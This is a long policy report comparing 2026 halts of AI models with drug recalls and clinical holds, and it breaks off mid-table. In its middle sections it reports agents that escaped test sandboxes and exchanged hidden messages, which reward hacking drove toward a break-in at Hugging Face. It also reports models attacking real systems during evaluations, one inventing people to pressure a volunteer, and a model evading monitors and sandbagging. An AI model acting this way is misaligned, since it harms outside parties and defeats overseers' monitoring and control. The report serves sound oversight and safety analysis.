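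Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. The order left Americans free to use Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Fable users send prompts and receive answers over the internet, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The department's export bureau had concluded in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

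The government's best argument may rest on *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. If enough answers can transfer the model's abilities, giving access to it is arguably a slow way of exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing because of how export rules treat ordinary software. Showing a foreign national a program's human-readable source code counts as a deemed export, but sharing the machine-readable version does not, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

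Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The model's weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but controlling them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, might also count as technology. A ban on all foreign use would then have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers, so the legal question again depends on the disputed evidence.

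No court ruled on whether the department had exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, the customer that made this argument in a lawsuit, had employees in Canada. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The order worked quickly because Fable is a hosted model. Customers use it by sending requests to servers and never have a copy, so once the servers stop running it, there is nothing to collect. In 1962, inspectors had to interview more than a thousand doctors about thalidomide tablets, and many patients still had some at home. Anthropic shut off Fable less than five hours after the letter arrived and brought it back the day after the controls ended. Such a shutdown is possible only while the company controls every working copy, so it would not work for a model whose weights people have downloaded.

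Although Fable was a hosted model, anyone who had already used it to find a flaw, or had saved its answers to train another model, could keep the results after the shutdown. The shutdown also caused trouble for customers because they got no notice, whereas Joseph Califano had given phenformin patients 90 days to change treatment. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their sales platforms and coding tools for software that used the models automatically, since some might not know where they relied on them.

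### What the order did to development

The order did not forbid Anthropic to train models, but it did cover the company's own staff. From 12 June, employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom had helped to build the models, could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A second letter on 26 June exempted them from the restriction on Mythos 5, but the one on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

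The order was therefore a deployment halt that also disrupted some development, more or less by accident. It restricted work based on the nationality of the person doing it, which has little to do with how dangerous the work is. An American engineer could still run Mythos 5 without its filters, give it new tools or train its successor. Anthropic also needed some development to continue, because it had to train a better classifier before the government would let Fable return. The order offered no protection against models that do harm before release, as unreleased models did in July when they broke into outside systems.

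### Rival models stayed on sale

GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 all remained available. How much this weakened the halt depends on the same dispute as the evidence does. If these models could do whatever the jailbroken Fable could, attackers could switch without losing anything, and the halt did almost nothing to limit them. If only a Mythos-class model was dangerous, they were poor substitutes, and the halt was almost fully effective. Anthropic's test results support the first view for the tasks in the Amazon report, but they do not show what an attacker could have done with every filter removed.

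Some security experts thought that even weaker models were dangerous. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan about a demonstration that week in which a less powerful Claude model had helped to "completely ransomware a machine". On that view, the government had halted one product in a class and left the others on the market.

The government soon extended its scrutiny to OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and made them widely available in July. The company called such reviews unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department had no similar leverage over Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi.

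### What changed before Fable returned

Talks in Washington reached an impasse within days of the order. But on 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organizations with access at any time. Fable stayed off the market for a few more days.

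The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders, because repairing a flaw requires finding it first. Anthropic did stop that technique, but the increase in false alarms suggests that Moussouris was right about the harm to defenders.

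Some users soon complained that Fable had become less useful. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes reports that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work. Not every refusal was new, because Fable had blocked some biology questions since its launch. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse the model had become.

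Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models before release, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, similar to the FDA's three recall classes. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It would presumably score higher on ease of discovery, since it needed only a plain request. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, though the two sides could still have disagreed about the scores.

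### Who should be able to halt a model?

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason for the halt had little to do with Fable's filters. Such a delay can make sense even if a model's safeguards are good, because no safeguard is perfect. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair their own defences.

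In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for a similar power in an essay days earlier, based on third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism.

There were reasons to suspect favouritism, or at least hostility. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the June order by celebrating the blacklisting, and Kahn reports that an unnamed official objected to Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". None of this proves that politics caused the order, but without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether the government would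 have treated another company the same way.

Members of Congress from both parties asked for such a standard. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four of them asked Lutnick what evidence the department had required, whether it had tested other companies' models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. The Cato Institute objected that even a strict approval system set up by Congress would have to include published reasons and a way to appeal. The FDA has to give a company written reasons for a clinical hold.

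Kessler told the House committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security, although further rules on releases were likely. Kessler also said companies now knew that the department had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the president's June order. Those arrangements are still formally voluntary, but a company that declines them now risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

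## Why can an AI model do harm before it is released?

Developers train and test a modern AI model by having it carry out tasks. A model working on a task by itself, called an *agent*, runs programs, opens files and uses software tools, often for hours without supervision. It works in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer meant to stop its actions from affecting other systems. If the sandbox fails, the model can harm outsiders months before any customer can use it.

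In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on a research prototype that was "never intended for public release", according to OpenAI (2026).

### From a missing file to a break-in

The first sign came during ordinary training, not a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent was mistakenly given an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files stored online when the agent had no internet access. The agent kept working on it and eventually made a failed attempt to get out through an internal service that supplied it with software. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone could exchange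 messages.

The dates below come from that report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator control of the internal service |
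| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| 4–5 July | The service crashes and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to stop the tests |
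| 20–21 July | OpenAI discovers its link to the intrusion and announces it |

OpenAI missed at least three chances to stop this. In late May a team saw agents using the message board, but did not trigger a wider response. On 27 June the on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over the internal service and repaired it, but the leaders in charge didn't understand that agents had been cooperating through it. The tests restarted two days later, and agents were online again within a day.

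An alert about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network ended the tests. It came 72 days after the first sign and three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI connected the agents to that break-in only when its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files the agents had collected.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own programs on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained keys to the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and a limited amount of private data. They used other people's accounts on four outside services. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a group of research computers, though OpenAI says the agents did not affect customer data or its products.

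### Why the agents did it

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model sometimes gets the result by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that both this kind of cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had increased as the run went on. The company had also deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate.

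The test, ExploitGym, gave the model many reasons to cheat. Its 898 tasks measure whether a model can find and exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release to the public. The agents sent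 more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

Within hours of setting up the board, the models had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to expect the scoring program to check how they had found each answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't include that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

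Agents were told to use only one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail, so unclear instructions are a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then joined in because it would help the group, though a few refused. However, Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks drove much of the search for ways to cheat.

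Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. The records were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation therefore gives some independent support to the account of what the agents did, but the explanation in terms of training comes only from OpenAI.

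### Weaker protection than the public products had

Customers use OpenAI's models with several protections in place. Filters stop dangerous hacking requests from reaching the model, standing instructions tell it to stay within its task, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran the July tests without these protections. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests.

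OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The company also found that the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when researchers repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT. It found that the reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Staff could have prevented the break-in if they had acted on that alert.

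OpenAI ran these tests, some of them preliminary, on its own safeguards after improving its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour. The monitors might have missed a new kind of misbehaviour. Still, it is hard to doubt that the unreleased model had less protection than the released ones, even though OpenAI describes it as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

There was reason to remove some of the protection, because a hacking test can't measure what a model can do if filters make it refuse. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But this is a reason to remove only the measures that stop the model from attempting the task. A monitor that watches for escapes and alerts a person doesn't affect the results, and OpenAI now requires one for tests of its most capable models.

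A ban on release would not have affected the research model, which OpenAI had no plan to release and only a small number of employees used. OpenAI had also accepted a restriction on deploying GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, but it limited only who outside the company could use the model. Sol's general release was set for 9 July, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), so the restriction was still in force when agents got back onto the internet on 8 July.

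### The incidents at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

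Anthropic had told these models that the test computers had no internet connection. The computers did have one, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests, so the models did not have to escape to reach the internet.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
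- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

The third model was not intended for general release either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

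Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It partly withdrew that explanation in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed and which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million records from tests and training and found no others as serious.

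Anthropic also re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in its attack, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but did not behave much better, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it kept attacking in most re-runs.

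The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience in late July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer in charge of a public software project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

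| Review | Records checked | Runs affected | Models |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI | Not comparable | About 700 agents | Research model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs | 6 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, research model |
| Anthropic, September | About 481 million transcripts | 7, including the 6 above | The same, plus an early version of Opus 4.6 |
| AISI | 122 runs | 10 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

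AISI's figures imply that 9 of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's July figures. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could not finish the task within the rules. Many of the runs Anthropic reviewed presumably gave the model neither the opportunity nor the motive to misbehave, so the difference in rates doesn't mean that the model behaved far worse in AISI's runs.

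Mythos 5 was already on limited release when AISI tested it, and according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's partners also use it without safeguards against hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was on general release by then, but AISI had turned off the model's hacking filters.

A deployment halt that covered outside testers would have prevented the AISI incident. The June export order, which barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5, would presumably have done so if it had still been in force. But such a halt would also have prevented the test that revealed the behaviour, and would have left Anthropic free to run similar tests itself.

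Anthropic and AISI caution that the incidents arose in unusual conditions, with the models instructed to hack something and the usual filters turned off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked it. That is reassuring about the risk to customers, but unusual conditions are common before release because developers have to find out the worst a model can do.

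### TGN1412

Drugs, too, can do harm long before they go on sale. In March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men were the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Their dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes they had severe headaches, fever and falling blood pressure, and within a day all six were critically ill as their organs began to fail. The drug had triggered a massive release of cytokines, the inflammatory proteins that later led the FDA to hold the trial of TKM-Ebola. All six men survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

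Britain's medicines regulator, which had approved the trial, suspended it at once and found no fault in the drug's manufacture or dose. The drug had seemed safe in animal tests because the monkeys' immune cells differed from human ones in a way nobody had recognised.

A ban on sales would have been as useless for TGN1412 as for OpenAI's research model, because the drug was years from the market. But TGN1412 could injure only the six men on the ward, and they had agreed to take an experimental drug, although they had no idea how dangerous it was. Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's test, and nobody at OpenAI had decided how many of Hugging Face's servers the test could reach.

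Staff could easily have limited the harm further. They gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, which left too little time to see how the first man reacted. If they had waited a day between volunteers, probably only one would have fallen ill. An expert group appointed by the British government later recommended spacing out volunteers this way, and it is now normal when people first receive a high-risk drug. In July, by contrast, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, many at the same time, and any discovery that one of them posted on the message board could help the rest.

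### Pathogen research

A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses is a closer parallel, because the research itself can endanger outsiders. In 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in their laboratory. The disease spread to others, and nine people fell ill in all, including one researcher's mother, who died. There was no product to recall or ban from sale, so protection depended on the laboratory's containment, and then on health officials tracing everyone the patients had met.

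The US government has twice paused part of this research. In October 2014, the White House halted new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more severe or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. It lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with a review of each proposed experiment. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had written a new policy.

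Both pauses stopped some virus research at the development stage because of what the experiments might reasonably be expected to produce, without waiting for an outbreak. Most virus research continued, and during the first pause the National Institutes of Health exempted some projects, such as adapting MERS to mice so that researchers could test treatments. But both pauses relied on the government's control of research money, so they did not bind laboratories with private or foreign funding. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training, so an American agency could not pause it by withholding a grant.

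Viruses copy themselves, which makes them more dangerous than the July agents in one important way. Anthropic says its models did not copy themselves out of the test systems. A nearer equivalent to an escaped virus would be what METR calls a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this danger inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI months before the Hugging Face break-in. METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. All four companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so the findings may be less critical than those of a compulsory inspection.

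### The share of harm that depends on release

The halting rule from the drug cases compares *p* × *H*, the expected harm that a halt would prevent, with *C*, the harm that the halt itself would do. It needs a correction when some of the harm comes before release. Let *H* now be all the harm the product would do over the period if the danger is real, and let *s* be the share of it that depends on release. A deployment halt prevents only that share, so it is warranted when

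*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

The rest of the expected harm, *p* × (1 − *s*) × *H*, continues as before.

In the earlier example, a drug taken by 100,000 patients would kill 50 of them in six months if the danger were real. If another 600 people were taking it in trials at the same risk, that would add 0.3 deaths, so *s* would be 50/50.3, or more than 99 per cent.

A hypothetical AI model, if dangerous, would do $60 million of damage in six months through customers who misuse it or whose agents go wrong. It would do another $40 million of damage whether or not the company releases it. Of this, $25 million would come from the model's own actions during training, tests and staff use, and $15 million from thieves who steal the weights. Here *s* is 60 per cent. The table assumes a 30 per cent probability that each danger is real. All the figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

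| Product | Harm after release | Harm without release | *s* | A deployment halt prevents, on average | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug on sale | 50 deaths | 0.3 deaths | 99.4% | 15 deaths | 0.09 deaths |
| AI model for customers | $60m | $40m | 60% | $18m | $12m |
| AI model for research only | $0 | $40m | 0% | $0 | $12m |

Stopping sales of the drug prevents nearly all of the expected damage. Halting deployment of the customer model may well be worth its cost, but it leaves 12 million dollars of expected damage. Halting deployment of the research model, which resembles the one at OpenAI, prevents none of the expected damage from that model.

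The share *s* depends on a product's stage as well as its type. TGN1412 had no customers in 2006, so its *s* was zero too, and only stopping the trial could protect anyone.

The costs and benefits of halting development need a separate comparison. Stopping all work on the hypothetical customer model would prevent an average of 7.5 million dollars in damage from the model's own actions. It would not prevent theft, because the weights remain on the company's computers unless someone locks them away. If a complete stop cost 50 million dollars in lost research, including research on safeguards, it would not be worthwhile. Suppose instead that hacking tests cause 15 million of the 25 million dollars in damage, and that suspending only those tests for repairs costs 2 million. The suspension would prevent 4.5 million in damage on average, more than twice its cost. Such a partial halt resembles a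 partial clinical hold, and both OpenAI and Anthropic chose partial halts after their incidents.

Better safeguards on products make a deployment halt less useful. If filters cut the damage through customers from 60 million dollars to 10 million but leave the 40 million from inside the company unchanged, *s* falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The model is safer overall, but a ban on release would not prevent four-fifths of the remaining damage. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved some way in this direction, with strong filters for the public and weaker protection in their own tests.

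Nobody has measured *s* for a real frontier model. It could still be close to 100 per cent, because the known damage from the 2026 incidents was modest, while released models have more than a billion users, some of them criminals. But harm before release is easy to miss, since often only the company has the records. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, when it was gathering documents for METR.

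## What did OpenAI and Anthropic stop when they paused training in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of the training and testing of models they had not yet released, but went on selling the models they had already released. By contrast, when a drug on sale proves dangerous, its maker usually stops selling it, and researchers may go on studying it. Most of the AI halts followed the break-ins that came to light that summer. But Anthropic had already interrupted some work in the spring because of faults in its training, and OpenAI was also worried about the hacking abilities of an unreleased model called Astra.

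### How OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first halt, which came immediately after the Hugging Face incident. The company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". OpenAI did not give the dates of that pause.

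On 6 August, OpenAI staff concluded from new test results that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

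| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses some work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports the two-week RL pause and says its largest RL run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
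| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's explanations varied slightly. On 18 August it attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra results, but Fortune (2026) reported that it also told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a time to repair the training systems after the break-in. The slowdown probably began because of the break-in and lasted longer because of the Astra results.

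### What kept running

OpenAI's products stayed on sale, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some training and testing of Astra also continued because that work already met the new rules. As OpenAI moved other work to more secure systems, it prioritized research on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in any of its announcements.

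The RL pause applied to models "intended for deployment", so it may not have covered further training of the research prototype behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later described the pause more vaguely, as covering "certain frontier training", which could include that prototype. The halt on running code in late July was broader because it depended on what a model could reach, not on whether customers would ever use it.

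The largest RL run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not directly delay the version that OpenAI released in September. It is unclear whether the run had begun, because OpenAI first called it "planned" and later said it had "restarted" it. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI required stronger isolation before work could resume. Programs written by a model had to run in tighter sandboxes, and the company rearranged its networks so that breaking into one service would not by itself give an agent access to the internet or other internal systems. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, like the one the agents had used to exchange notes.

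A new system also had to monitor more of the work. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

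The new rule changes the burden of proof inside the company. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong. The FDA applies a similar standard when it puts a proposed trial on hold because the sponsor has supplied too little information. But the FDA's decision binds the sponsor, while OpenAI's rule depends on its own staff being willing to interrupt expensive work.

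For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted evidence that the model would behave well. It first did smaller training runs and studied the results, much as researchers start a new drug at a low dose. OpenAI didn't publish how good the results had to be, so outsiders can't tell how close the run came to staying on hold.

Monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, which is less than 20 per cent of the computing power for the whole training run. If a run uses 60 units of computing power to have the model attempt tasks and 40 to adjust its weights, monitoring the attempts would add 12 units, raising the total by 12 per cent. OpenAI will not bill customers for monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in had probably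 cost another 4 to 15 million dollars. OpenAI has not estimated the cost of the delays to its research, which may have been the largest cost.

### Halting on suspicion

"Cannot rule out" is a far lower standard of evidence than most drug withdrawals have met. Most withdrawals relied on case reports, which are weak evidence but concern patients who fell ill, and the withdrawals often came years after the first report. OpenAI paused work on Astra within a day of its staff's conclusion, and Astra was not known to have attacked anyone.

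OpenAI used the phrase to mean that Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests to make a Critical rating a real possibility. That is a stronger claim than the literal one, which would justify halting almost anything because no set of tests can rule out a danger completely. It is still closer to the FDA's reasons for holding a trial than to its reasons for ending a drug's sale.

The halting rule, *p* × *H* > *C*, helps explain why so little evidence could be enough. Suppose pausing the less secure work on Astra cost 20 million dollars, and an escape or theft during that time would do 2 billion dollars of damage. The pause would be worthwhile if the probability of an escape or theft were above 1 per cent. That probability is lower than the chance that Astra is Critical, because a model with dangerous abilities may never use them or be stolen. Even so, a partial pause costs so little that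 a company doesn't need to wait for proof. A full halt to Astra's development would have needed much better evidence.

The suspicion was correct. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that material from the test had got into the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, experts had Astra attack a well-protected web browser. It produced a web page that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened the page.

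### Critical, then released

OpenAI released Astra two days after it confirmed the danger. A dangerous rating need not prevent a release if the safeguards are good enough, and natalizumab returned to the market despite its known risk. But the FDA approved natalizumab's return, whereas OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It had said earlier that it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

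Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only selected testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now encrypts saved copies of the model, and a model like Astra must pass an alignment test before staff can use it internally. The alignment test applies before release, which is when the July agents caused damage.

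OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test the agents had tried to cheat on, and added decoy systems that a model might attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra did not try in any.

This is a large improvement, but the rule of three applies here too. If OpenAI ran 200 such tests, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent, or 150 agents in every 10,000. The rule also assumes that Astra behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, which is doubtful for models that can recognise an evaluation.

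Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. But monitoring was one of the main conditions for restarting work, so the company now relies more on a safeguard that has become less dependable.

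### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic interrupted its training at least three times. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. The model was leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even when no reviewer existed, and had learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before these habits appeared, changed the tasks that had encouraged them, and resumed training.

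In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning (RL) environments for about a month. Each environment has a task, software in which the model attempts it, and a way to score the result. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. It does not say that training stopped.

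That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had by early summer.

After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. Engineers designed the version used in training so that it would not reward the model for evading it. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review or a better classifier. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a pause in the training of unreleased models, but Anthropic's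 own account limits the pause to the riskier environments.

There is some evidence that environments were the right thing to halt. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

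The experiment used a concentrated set of known bad environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few of them do among thousands of sound ones. Anthropic also admits that its repairs were incomplete. Its automated monitors sometimes correctly flagged a faulty environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning and left the environment in training.

### Comparison with a partial clinical hold

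The AI pauses were similar in scope to a partial clinical hold, but the companies chose when to start and end them.

| Halt | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
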